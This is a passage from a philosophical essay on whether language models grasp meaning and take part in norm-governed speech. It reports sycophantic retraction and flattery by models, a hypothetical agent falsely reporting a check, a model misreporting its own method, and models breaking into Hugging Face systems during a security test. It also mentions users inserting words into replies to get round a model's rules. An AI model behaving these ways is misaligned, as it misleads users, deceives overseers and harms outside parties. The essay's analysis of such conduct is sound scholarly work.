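Searle answered that such a practice gives the machine only *borrowed* meaning. A road map is about roads because people made it and use it that way. In his view, a computer's symbols are likewise about things only because its programmers and users understand them, whereas a person's thoughts have *original* meaning, which does not depend on anyone else's interpretation. Durt makes a similar point about a machine that writes novels. The machine produces black dots on white paper, and there would be no novel if nobody could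 understand the dots. The reader may then credit the machine with understanding that she supplied herself.

The signs on a map or a printed page get their meaning from people, but people also borrow meaning from one another. Many people who talk about beeches couldn't tell one from an elm, so they rely on others who can. If borrowing meaning ruled out understanding, these people wouldn't understand the word "beech".

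On the norm-based account, original meaning belongs to a practice, and people share in it by taking part. A child learns the word "red" from her mother and then uses it to make claims of her own, which a map never does. Searle would reply that the practice has meaning only because conscious minds take part in it, which is close to what Chisholm told Sellars. Without a separate argument for that claim, the fact that a machine learned its words from us doesn't settle whether it shares in their original meaning. That depends largely on whether the machine uses the words or is only something that people use, like a map.

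### What a text-only system lacks

Someone who rejects Searle's argument may still think that a system trained only on text lacks something the norm-based account requires. Entry moves usually start from perception and exit moves end in action, but a model that completes "The cloth is" with "scarlet" has not looked at any cloth.

In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom distinguishes three versions of inferentialism that differ on how much perception and action matter. *Weak inferentialism* says only that an expression must play some role in inference to have a conceptual meaning. *Strong inferentialism*, which Brandom accepts, says that an expression's inferential role fixes its meaning, as long as this role includes the circumstances in which people may apply the expression and the consequences of applying it. Those circumstances and consequences can include what people see and do. *Hyper-inferentialism*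 says that inferences from one claim to another are enough to fix meaning. This is plausible for "if", but not for "dog", whose meaning depends partly on what people say when they see dogs.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, suggest that models trained only on text may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism. *Multimodal* models, which also take in images or sound, could fit the strong version. If Brandom is right, a text-only model might fully grasp "if" and "plus" while missing part of the use of "scarlet". Arai and Tsugawa don't think the difference between the two kinds of model affects their own comparison of models with Brandom's theory, because one can extend it to multimodal models.

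It may still understand "scarlet" to some extent without that part. Strong inferentialism is a view about what gives a word its meaning in a language, and it doesn't require every speaker to be able to make every move. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that people blind from birth reason about colour much as sighted people do. Both groups expected two examples of an unfamiliar natural kind to share a colour more often than two unfamiliar household objects. But blind people have other senses, so they can recognise soup even if they can't recognise scarlet.

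A text-only model has a much more limited set of moves. It can label a sentence as a question, an insult or German. This is an entry move, because the model is responding to the sentence itself rather than to a description of it. Writing a reply is also an action in the world, since the reply may lead a reader to act.

Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a being could think without ever having had senses. He calls such a being a *pure thinker* and asks us to imagine one that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one and one make two and later proves that there are infinitely many primes. We seem able to conceive of such a being, so he thinks we should accept that it is possible unless we find a reason not to.

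Chalmers then looks for such a reason in theories that tie thought to the senses, the body or the surroundings. In each case he finds good support for the claim that *some* thoughts depend on these things, but not that all do. For instance, the concept of red seems to depend partly on vision, but it is much less plausible that the concept of two does. He also imagines a pure thinker that can read and write. It could pick up the name "Obama" from sentences about Obama, as people do from newspapers, though it would have only a partial grasp of "red".

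Being able to imagine something is rather weak evidence that it is possible, since people can also imagine impossible things, such as water that isn't H2O. But inferentialism independently supports the possibility of understanding arithmetic without perception or feeling, because the rule that adding one to a number adds one to the sum does not refer to how anything looks or feels. Chalmers claims only that language models' lack of senses does not show that they don't think.

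### Images and tools

Searle considered giving the computer a body. He imagined the room inside a robot, with some of the slips coming from its camera and some of the man's replies moving its arms. The man would not know this and would still have only shapes to work with, so Searle concluded that a camera merely adds more symbols.

Chalmers raises a similar puzzle about multimodal models. An image reaches the model as a string of numbers, just as text does, and one could write the image file as text and give it to a text-only model. It seems odd that this small change of format would determine whether a system has sensory concepts. He tentatively suggests that a text-only model reading such a file might also count as sensing.

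The norm-based account distinguishes images from text by where the numbers come from. A photograph of a cloth depends on the cloth's colour, while a sentence about it depends on what somebody chose to write. If a model reliably answers "scarlet" when given photographs of scarlet cloth, people can infer from its answer that the cloth is probably scarlet, just as they could when Ana said it. An image can therefore provide an entry move even if the model processes it the same way as text. The man in the robot can't tell which slips came from the camera, but that doesn't rule out an entry move, since people can see without any single neuron identifying which signals came from the eye.

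Images may improve a model's performance less than one would expect. Chalmers reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4, released in 2023, on standard examinations with and without image input, and the scores were usually very close. He also cites studies by Ellie Pavlick and others in which models trained only on text represented colours in almost the same arrangement as multimodal models did. These results concern older models, and written examinations don't test visual perception. A text-only model that places scarlet nearer to crimson than to green has learned something about colours, but it can't say which cloth on a table is scarlet unless someone describes them.

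Developers now connect many models to tools that can search the web, send a message or run code. These tools add exit moves, which are steps from language to action. If a model writes "I will now run the test" and the test then runs, its words have led to action, much as a person's words do when she says "I will now raise my hand" and then raises it.

Brandom (2006) says in *Intentionality as a Pragmatically Mediated Semantic Relation* that the most basic way of being directed at objects is dealing with them in a feedback loop, the same kind through which he thinks children learn to talk. One can't describe hammering without mentioning hammers and nails, so the objects are part of the practice, and nobody has to connect words to them afterwards. Talking about things develops out of dealing with them in this way. A model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and corrects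 the program goes through the same kind of loop, and the program is part of what it does. A thermostat goes through a loop too, but Brandom also requires the states guiding the loop to stand in relations of inference and incompatibility.

People talk about much more than programs and messages. Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, accept that the statistics of text reflect meaning, but only partly, because written words are just one part of how people use language. Tools add some of the missing parts, for example by letting a model order soup, but they don't let it taste the soup.

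### Borrowing names from a community

Referring to someone by name may not require perception at all. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start by comparing ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with Luke, a logic student who texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

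Luke has never met Peano. Suppose the false sentence he repeats is the only one he has read about him. His only substantial belief about Peano then fits Gödel better, so it can't be what makes his word refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen follow Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in saying that the word refers to Peano because of its history. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. A language model trained on the same sentence got the name through the same chain. People who object that models receive only strings of symbols therefore overlook the history of those strings.

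They argue only that the usual reasons for excluding a model from the right community of speakers are unconvincing. They don't claim to have proved that the model belongs, and whether its words refer depends on that. They also distinguish whether a model's *words* refer from whether the *model* refers to anything, which limits what their argument can show about thought. When a printer prints "Peano", the word refers to Peano because it has the right history, but the printer isn't thinking about him.

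Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words don't even have literal meaning, because that would require certain intentions that models can't plausibly have. They point out that Kripke himself required a speaker who borrows a name to intend to use it as others do. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner likewise warn that a causal link inherited from human language may not be enough. They mention a proposal that training on human judgements could supply what is missing, because it holds a model's answers to a standard outside the text.

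The objection is a fair reading of Kripke, but it is less clear what the intention amounts to. Luke probably never thought "I shall use this name as my textbook does." We can tell that he defers to others because, if his teacher says that he has confused Peano with Gödel, he accepts that he was wrong about Peano rather than replying that by "Peano" he meant whoever proved the theorem. If deferring consists in using a name this way, a model could do it too, but an ant trail could not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably say that accepting a correction also needs an intention. That would take us back to whether intentions can consist in the use of signs.

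### Learning a practice through its talk

The British sociologist Harry Collins argues that a person can understand a whole practice without doing it. He spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, but never built a detector or did their calculations. He calls what he acquired *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about a practice as its members do without being able to carry it out.

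In a test that *Nature* reported in 2006, Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions about gravitational-wave physics. Nine other researchers in the field then tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins.

Collins argues that science would be impossible without this kind of expertise. The woman who makes a detector's mirrors can't do the work of the man who analyses its data, but they have to understand each other well enough to plan together. They learn most of what they know about each other's work by talking. Judgements that come from practical experience enter the language, where a fluent listener can pick them up. But Collins says that nobody learns to ride a bicycle this way, and that the language wouldn't exist if nobody did the practical work.

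His argument supports the idea that a language model could understand a practice through texts about it, as long as other people carry the practice on. But Collins learned about detectors after a lifetime of handling other objects, and a text-only model has handled none. A closer comparison is Madeleine, a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy, and had never used her hands, but she spoke fluently and knew a great deal from books others had read to her. The computer scientist Doug Lenat cited her against Dreyfus's claim that a thinking machine would need a body. Dreyfus replied that she did have a body with an inside and an outside, that she could feel, and that people moved her about.

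Dreyfus was right about Madeleine, so we can't conclude from her case that a system with no body would understand what she did. But the same point makes his claim harder to test. Everyone who has learned to talk has had some kind of body, so we can't learn from human cases how much of a body is necessary.

### Sensation and thought

Dreyfus mentioned that Madeleine could feel, and some philosophers think feeling matters more than whether a system can move or see. Sellars would have disagreed, at least about thinking. In *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*, deVries (2011) explains that Sellars treated sensations and thoughts as separate components of experience, so a thought must be possible without any sensory component.

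Sellars uses the example of a pink ice cube. Someone who looks at it may think that it is pink and cold, but she sees its pinkness and only believes that it is cold. In his terms, something pink is present to her in a way other than being thought of. A system without sensations might think that the cube is pink in the way that she thinks it is cold.

deVries also mentions blindsight, in which people with damage to the brain's visual areas respond correctly to things that they say they can't see. This suggests that correct reports can occur without visual sensation. The evidence is limited, though, because people with blindsight often say that they are guessing, and most of them could once see normally.

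Brandom separates *sapience* from *sentience* to explain what a person reporting a colour has that a parrot lacks. The parrot may see the colour as vividly as she does, so sensation can't be the difference. He therefore says little about sensation and describes perception as a reliable tendency to respond to things. deVries thinks this is a serious fault. Iron reliably responds to water by rusting, but it doesn't perceive the water. Brandom can answer that rust has no role in inference. That explains why iron has no concepts but not what seeing is like for a person, and deVries is right that Brandom leaves this out.

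### Sapience without sentience

The parrot is sentient but not sapient. A system that used concepts but felt nothing would be sapient without being sentient, and the philosopher Ryan Simonelli argues in "Sapience without Sentience" that language models may be such systems. A system could master the inferences and exclusions that Brandom requires by learning how people use words, and we can describe what it masters without mentioning feeling. So if inferentialism is right, a model's lack of feeling does not by itself prevent it from having concepts.

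This conclusion goes further than Chalmers's argument. His pure thinkers have no senses, but he imagines them as conscious, with the experience of thinking and reasoning.

One may object that a system that feels nothing can't be bound by a norm, because nothing matters to it. The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is "that computers don't give a damn". Brandom's villagers can enforce their rule about the hut because a beating hurts. Even a milder penalty, such as being barred from a festival, works only on someone who wants to go. A chatbot that withdraws a false claim doesn't seem to lose anything.

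But a norm can bind someone who doesn't care about it. A tenant who is indifferent to his lease still owes the rent. Ben lost his right to say "crimson" when Ana challenged him, whether or not he was embarrassed. The objection is more convincing as a claim about what leads anyone to *keep* to norms. If Ben hadn't cared at all whether he was entitled to his claims, he would never have withdrawn this one. A machine also needs something that leads it to keep to norms. Training can give a model a tendency to withdraw claims it can't support, but it is an open question whether only a feeling could do the rest of what caring does in people.

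In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a man he calls Elliot, who found after an operation for a brain tumour that subjects which had once moved him strongly no longer did. Elliot still did well on tests of moral reasoning and of foreseeing the consequences of actions. But he could not hold a job, he lost his savings in bad ventures, and after one series of tests he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. He seems to have kept his grasp of what people ought to do despite losing much of his feeling. However, he had learned those norms before his illness, so his case doesn't show that someone could learn them without ever having felt anything.

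Elliot's case suggests that a lack of feeling would matter less for doing sums than for keeping promises. A system that feels nothing might still work out that 68 plus 57 is 125. But if it promised to call at six, anyone relying on that promise would want to know what, if not caring, would make it call.

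## Does a language model take part in the practice or only produce what fits it?

Someone who relies on a promise can complain if the speaker breaks it, and the speaker will usually apologise or explain. A chatbot can produce an apology too, but it may only be producing the words that tend to follow a complaint, without answering the complaint.

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes *norm conformance* from *norm participation*. Conformance is producing what a norm requires. Participation also involves treating the norm as a reason, which people can offer, ask for and dispute. A program that captions photographs conforms to a norm if it puts "There is a tiger" under pictures of tigers. A person who says "There is a tiger" can also respond when a friend objects that the animal has spots and that tigers have stripes. She can look again, and then defend her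 claim or give it up.

She can also dispute the norm itself. In 1893 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables, because importers paid duty on vegetables but not on fruit. It ruled that they were vegetables for this purpose, although botanists call them fruit. Both sides knew what a tomato was but disagreed about which use of the words should count.

Schlangen rejects the idea that a sufficiently accurate program would never need correcting, which would make conforming to the norms as good as taking part in the practice. He argues that this idea assumes a single correct set of norms that a program could find in its data. A word like "weed" has no such set, since one gardener may plant what another pulls up. He also notes that corrections are very common, citing a study of several languages in which speakers tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every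 1.4 minutes.

### Five conditions for taking part

Schlangen's distinction is easier to apply if we list what participants do. Ana and Ben, who disagreed about the colour of a cloth, did several of these things. A speaker takes part in a practice to the extent that she:

1. answers a challenge with a reason that bears on it, as Ana did when she said that Ben had seen the cloth under a bluish lamp;
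2. repairs misunderstandings, for example by saying which cloth she meant;
3. withdraws a claim when she has lost the right to it, along with anything that depended on it, so that if Ben had also said that his crimson scarf matched the cloth, he would have to take that back too;
4. holds other people to the standard that she accepts for herself, whoever they are;
5. bears the consequences of what she says, for example because people stop taking her word about colours.

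We can test the first four by reading what a speaker says in a conversation. The fifth depends on what happens to her afterwards.

### Models under challenge

Current chatbots usually meet the second condition. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton describes an exchange in which a user asks what Paris is known for and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When the user says she meant Paris, Texas, the model apologises and mentions the town's replica of the tower, which has a cowboy hat on top.

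Challenges to a claim are harder. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* describes a small test of Claude Sonnet from November 2025. The opening prompt asked for 150 to 200 words on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude answered that adults should be free to choose their relationships, and that AI companions can give "genuine comfort" but also carry risks such as dependency. It concluded that a ban would be disproportionate and regulation would be better.

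Claude was then asked to reconsider in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It accepted that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps rather than banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate lonely people, those people's choices are less free than Claude assumed in its first answer. Claude did not revise that assumption or explain why the comparison with dating apps still held.

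The last prompt presented a finding that AI companions make users more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. Claude acknowledged that this conflicted with its earlier claim about comfort, and allowed that a ban would be easier to defend if the data showed severe and widespread harm. But it never retracted the earlier claim in its own voice. Muhammad concludes that the model described how a reasonable speaker would revise her view without revising its own.

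This seems a little harsh. Muhammad stipulated the finding, and nobody has to withdraw a claim because someone imagines evidence against it. If a friend asked Ana to suppose that the lamp had been white all along, she could reply "Then I'd have been wrong" and go on believing that the cloth was scarlet. The criticism of the second answer is better, because there the new considerations bore on a premise Claude had relied on. But this was one conversation about a disputed policy, with no human answers for comparison. Muhammad grants that many people would have answered much the same way, and replies that others can hold a person to what she said last week.

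Factual questions make a better test, since we can tell whether a changed answer is better. Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) gave models classification tasks and then asked, in various ways, whether they were sure. The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 per cent. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) replied to models' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and an early version of Claude wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions.

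These models withdrew their claims, but the third condition is to withdraw a claim when one has lost the right to it, and "Are you sure?" gives no reason to think a claim is false. A speaker who withdraws every claim when questioned follows the norms for claims no better than one who never withdraws any. Sharma and colleagues traced the habit partly to the people who rate answers in training, who sometimes preferred an answer that agreed with them to a correct one. They also found that the models praised an argument more warmly when the user said he liked it, which breaches the fourth condition.

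Models from 2023 are very old, and developers have since tried to train this habit out of them. The results of a later experiment are more mixed. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues (2025) asked models a question with two possible answers, showed them advice from another model, and let them answer again. The models changed their answers less often when they could see their first answer than when the researchers hid it. The first answer therefore worked a little like a commitment, because it affected what the model went on to claim. But the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their first answer.

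The third condition also requires a speaker to withdraw whatever depended on the claim. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested this with about 5,000 changes to single facts. If the fact about who a man's mother is changes, for example, the model should also change its answer about his grandmother. When the researchers changed a fact by altering values inside the network, the model often failed to change the related answers. It did better when they stated the new fact in the prompt. So models can work out at least some consequences of a correction made within a conversation.

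None of this evidence suggests that a model could not meet the first four conditions. They are matters of degree, and people often fail to meet them too.

### Do people merely use models within the practice?

Even if a model met the first four conditions as well as most people do, philosophers would still disagree about whether it was taking part. At one extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is already a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, such as that it answers questions, and infer other abilities from them. They think that answering a question requires knowledge, and that knowledge requires belief. But a speaking clock also answers a question, and nobody thinks it has beliefs. Before we infer that a chatbot has knowledge or beliefs, we have to know whether it answers questions as a person does or as a clock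 does.

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann accepts that language models' words have meaning but denies that the models act. His "Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need" (2024) is about the *symbol grounding problem*, the problem of how the symbols in a machine could connect with things in the world. He argues that it arises only if we think of meaning as something we have to attach to symbols, or if we suppose that the model thinks in an inner language like the one Fodor described. The problem does not arise if words have meaning because of the norms for using them.

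In another article from the same year, Gubelmann argues that language models cannot yet perform speech acts, such as asserting and promising, because using language is normally a way of acting, and acting requires intentions. Following Kant, he thinks that only an organism, which maintains itself and has purposes of its own, can have intentions, whereas a model is a mechanism that serves other people's purposes. The two articles are consistent, since a sentence can mean that the shop shuts at six even if nobody has asserted it. But the second article relies on a view of organisms that is not part of the norm-based account, which describes what an intention does and leaves open what kind of thing can have one.

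Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, think Gubelmann concedes too much even in the first article. They distinguish taking part in a norm-governed practice from being something people use within it. When a model prints "Paris is the capital of France", the person who runs the model and reads the output is responsible for the claim. They argue that training on human judgements doesn't change this, because the model cannot understand a reward as a reason or consider whether to accept it.

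Floridi and colleagues are right about rewards, but the same is true of a child's first lessons. What matters is how a learner later responds to reasons. A user who writes "You forgot to carry the one" gives the model a reason in words that applies only to that sum. Floridi and colleagues also say that commitments "presuppose conscious agency and mental states". But Brandom tries to explain mental states in terms of commitments, so they would first have to show that his order of explanation is wrong.

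Fenoglio's argument in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) depends less on what happens inside the model. He holds that a model's outputs lead people to keep score, but the model keeps none. Conversation with a model is one-sided, he says, because only people enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what happens, and an output has no standing until a person takes it up. He thinks more capable models would not change this, because the test for being a participant is "not behavioral but positional". Similarly, when a group of models settles on a shared name for something, he regards their convention as only a stable pattern until people treat it as a norm.

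Two of these three differences are doubtful. Chatbots often point out people's mistakes. Fenoglio could reply that such a correction counts only if a person accepts it, but Ben could also have rejected what Ana said about the lamp. And a letter that nobody opens has no effect on anyone's score, even if a person wrote it. The remaining difference is accountability, the fifth condition. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a position in the practice, and so whether machines could become accountable.

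Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, calls a model's outputs "degenerate speech acts", which look like assertions but commit nobody to anything. He rejects the idea that a model speaks on someone else's behalf, as a press officer does, because it is usually unclear whose behalf that would be. He also rejects a comparison with small children, whose first assertions are incomplete, because he thinks models respond only to statistical patterns. He prefers to say that users play a kind of make-believe, treating the output as if someone had asserted it.

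Make-believe describes some conversations with chatbots, but someone who asks a chatbot when her train leaves is not pretending. She believes that it leaves at 9.15, and she will miss it if the chatbot was wrong. It is also often clear on whose behalf a chatbot speaks, for example when it answers questions on an airline's website.

The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes a middle position. Belshaw reports in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it."* that Wolfendale compares a model's outputs to rumours. A rumour has content that people can challenge and trace to its source, even though no one person means it. The comparison shows how words can mean something without a speaker who intends them to. But it understates what a chatbot can do, because people can ask a chatbot to give reasons for its output, which they can't do with a rumour.

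Leighton also takes a position between the extremes, arguing that models already take part in the practice in one sense. They are *norm-sensitive*, because they follow inferences, repair misunderstandings and adjust when corrected. Their words are not about the world if meaning requires a speaker's intentions, but they can be if meaning depends on the practice of using and correcting words. Whichever theory of meaning one adopts, Leighton thinks models are not *norm-responsible*, because they do not recognise their claims as commitments of their own.

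### Can something with nothing to lose take part?

Leighton and Fenoglio both believe that a model has no standing to lose. If Ana is often wrong about colours, people will stop asking her about them, whereas a chatbot that has misled one user normally starts its next conversation in the same position as before.

A Canadian tribunal took the same view in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger about refunds for bereaved travellers. The information was wrong, and the passenger had relied on it. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. Schlangen had recommended the same principle two years earlier, writing that organisations must take responsibility for the "commitments" of the systems they deploy.

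But who pays does not settle who made the claim. If a clerk at the airline's desk had given the passenger the same wrong information, the airline might well have had to pay too, and nobody would deny that the clerk had said it. The difference is that the clerk's manager could also reprimand her, and her colleagues might start checking what she tells people.

Developers can give a model something similar. An *agent*, a model that uses tools to carry out a long task, might order stock for a shop. It would have an account, a record of its past reports, and permission to spend up to £500 at a time. If it falsely reported that it had checked the storeroom, the owner might cut its limit to £50, and other agents that consult the record might stop relying on its reports. The agent would then have less of a right to spend the money and to have others believe what it reports.

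Losing its spending limit does not show that the agent takes part in the practice, since a bank card can lose its limit too. The other four conditions would set the agent apart. Suppose it can dispute the entry in its record, cancel the orders that depended on its false report, and object when another agent reports a check that it did not make. Then cutting its limit is a response to what it claimed, and it can answer that response. If it can do none of these things, an owner who cuts its limit is only changing a setting.

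Fenoglio would say that the agent's powers are still only delegated. He discusses an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, while trying to do well in a security test, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He points out that people had set the goal and the permissions and had to answer for the result. He is right, and this is a good reason not to let companies blame their software. But an airline clerk also has authority of her own to speak for the airline, even though it was delegated to her. Treating an agent as accountable need not make its owner any less accountable.

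Leighton has a different doubt about agents with memory, that an agent can find an old statement in a file without owning it. A model may reason its way to one answer today and the opposite answer tomorrow, without any pressure to reconcile them. To be responsible for its reasoning, it would have to identify the earlier reasoning as its own, treat it as a constraint on what it says now, and resolve any conflict by defending, revising or retracting something. Leighton calls this lack a conceptual problem that better training will not fix, but also says that the argument applies only to current systems. The second description seems more accurate, because a system could meet each of the three requirements and we could test whether it did.

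It is harder to say what would have the standing. The shop's owner could replace the model with one from another company, and the new model would take over a record made by the old one. Or she could close the account and open a new one with the same model, which would then have a clean record. People cannot escape their records so easily. A standing could still belong to an account, since a company can replace all its staff and still owe what it owed before. But then the account has the commitments and the model does the reasoning, and it is not obvious that any single thing does both, which is a problem for anyone who wants to conclude that the *model* thinks.

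One can also reply that nobody starts with standing as a speaker. Adults treat a baby's noises as attempts at words, out of what Sellars called courtesy. Schlangen cites a study by Roberta Golinkoff (1986) in which about half of the attempts by infants aged twelve to eighteen months led to some kind of repair. A child becomes a speaker partly because people treat her as one, so perhaps a model could too.

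The comparison with children shows that someone can make a claim without bearing every consequence of it. When a four-year-old says that she didn't break the window, her parents can tell her that her claim is false, even though they will pay for the glass. But treating a young child as a speaker makes sense only because she changes. She remembers many of her corrections, starts to correct her parents, and eventually answers for herself, whereas a doll would do none of this even if a family treated it as a speaker for ten years. A chatbot that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next gives us little reason to expect such a change. We have more reason to expect it from an agent whose corrections last and whose word other people and agents learn to trust or distrust.

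So an ordinary chatbot takes part in the practice only within a conversation, and only in some respects, while a persistent agent could in principle take part more fully. That would depend on how the agent behaves and how people decide to treat it.

### Do models change a community's norms?

Models may affect the norms of human speakers even if they take no part in the practice. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) collects estimates of how much of what people now read was written partly by models. Writers used them on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. By late that year, writers were using them for about 14 per cent of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24 per cent in corporate ones. A preprint by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reports that words typical of ChatGPT have become more common in unscripted speech, and that people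 pick up a chatbot's word choices after a short exposure.

According to Liapis and Panagopoulos, a pattern that began with a model can become a norm if people repeat it, select it and build it into their institutions. They do not claim that a model's outputs have any authority of their own, and more frequent use does not by itself change a norm. Suppose models called both scarlet and crimson cloth "deep red", and shops copied the phrase into their catalogues. If shop assistants then began to correct customers who insisted on the difference, the norms for colour words would have changed, but only people would have done the correcting.

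In that example, a model influences the norms the way printing influenced spelling. Unlike a printing press, however, models also correct people's spelling every day. In an experiment Liapis and Panagopoulos cite, suggestions from a model moved the writing of Indian participants towards Western styles. A writer who accepts such a suggestion may later correct a colleague in the same way. The model has then done part of the job Sellars gave to the child's mother. But the mother knew which word she was trying to teach and could have said why the child was wrong, whereas the writer may never ask the model for a reason.

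## Do present language models have intentions, memories and understanding on this account?

When a chatbot corrects a sentence for a writer, we naturally say that it meant to improve the sentence, remembered what she had asked for and understood the words. On the norm-based account, each of these descriptions applies only under certain conditions. Several of these conditions concern what causes the chatbot's words, which we can't learn just by reading its output. Researchers can learn more by changing the activity inside the network and seeing how the output changes, and they can do this far more precisely than anyone can with a person.

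### Planning a rhyme

An intention should guide the choice of means as well as bring about the action, and writing a couplet is a small test of both. A poet usually has the final word in mind before she starts the second line, because otherwise she may reach the end without finding a rhyme. A language model produces its text word by word, so one might expect it to start the line without a rhyme in mind and look for one only at the end.

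In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often plans ahead. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then helped to produce words leading up to "rabbit", such as "like". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's wording led to "habit" instead.

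The researchers also inserted plans of their own by activating features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70 per cent of cases, the model ended the next line with the inserted word. It also wrote the rest of the line to suit the word. After a line about moonlight, it wrote about a meadow when the word was "green" and about the path of a lone white rabbit when the word was "rabbit". In the carrot poem, the researchers also tried changing the plan at other points, but the change worked only at the line break.

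So Claude was in a state that came before the word, helped to cause it and shaped the words leading up to it. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, perhaps because their method missed some. Other models may plan less. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three, they could read the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break. But when they altered this activity, they found that only Gemma-3-27B used it to guide the line, so the information in the other models was not a plan.

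Even in Claude, the state may be a prediction rather than an intention, because the network first learned to predict what other people had written. Its "rabbit" features amount to a forecast of what the poet will say when it reads half of a poet's couplet, but the same features lead to its own word when it writes the couplet itself. Anscombe's contrast between the shopper's list and the detective's record suggests a way to tell prediction from intention. When the word that appears is not the one the model was going to say, we can check whether the model treats the word or its earlier state as the mistake.

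### Disowning a word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He filled in the model's reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The models usually said it was an accident.

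He then repeated the test after tampering with the model's earlier activity. He found a pattern for "bread" by recording the model's activity when it was about to tell someone about bread and subtracting its average activity for other words. He added this pattern while the model was reading the sentence, before "bread" appeared in its reply. Claude Opus 4.1 apologised less often, and in some cases it accepted the word as its own and explained why bread had come to mind.

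Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Inserting the pattern for a random word did not reduce the apologies as much, so the effect depended on the match between the pattern and the word. Inserting the right pattern later, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word, did not have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest models he tested, showed the effect most strongly. He ran the experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025.

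The text was the same whether or not Lindsey had inserted the pattern, so the model must have used its own earlier state as well as the words to decide whether it had meant the word. It also treated the mismatch as a fault in what it had said, as the shopper does when he finds that he has picked up margarine. But Lindsey suggests a simpler explanation, that the network compares the word with its earlier prediction of what it would say. A program that flagged unlikely words could do that. Developers also train Claude models to notice words that users have inserted into their replies, because people do this to get round a model's rules. The apology may therefore express something closer to surprise than to recognition that the model failed to do what it meant.

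The model did worst at giving reasons. After Lindsey inserted "bread", it made up a connection between bread and the sentence, although the real cause was his tampering. In one case it noticed that its explanation was bizarre and backed away from it. People also make up reasons, as the shoppers did for their choice of stockings, and few people have a reason for the first word that comes to mind. But a model from the same family also gave a false account of how it added numbers, although in that case there was a method to report.

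These experiments show short-lived states that have much of the function of an intention to say a word. The plan for a rhyme lasts for a line, whereas the woman who meant to call at six kept her intention all afternoon. A model that works on a task for several hours needs some way to keep track of what it is doing.

### Where a model could keep a memory

Whether a model remembers an event, as the woman remembers her promise, depends partly on how the event led to what the model says now. A language model can keep information in its weights (the numerical values set during training), in the current conversation, or in external records that a program later copies into the conversation.

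When a language model says that Gödel proved arithmetic incomplete, it computes the sentence from its weights and the question. *Schrodinger's Memory* (2024) contrasts this with a database, which stores the sentence and looks it up, and argues that we can find out what a network remembers only by asking it. The paper concludes that human memory works in fundamentally the same way. The comparison is a useful reminder that a memory trace need not be a copy, but it leaves out how the ability to answer arose. That matters because Martin and Deutscher's man with the head injury could answer questions about the crash he saw, and still didn't remember it.

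The model encountered writing about Gödel's proof in training, but it didn't witness the proof either. If it can recite a poem, it has retained something from the texts that contained the poem, but it usually can't say when it encountered them or tell them apart. At best, it is like the painter who retained what the farm looked like without knowing he had seen it.

Models more plausibly remember the conversation they are in. Suppose a user mentions that her sister is allergic to nuts and, twenty messages later, asks for a cake recipe. The model leaves out the almonds and, when she asks why, replies that she mentioned her sister's allergy. It took part in that exchange, represents it correctly and can distinguish what she said from general facts about cakes.

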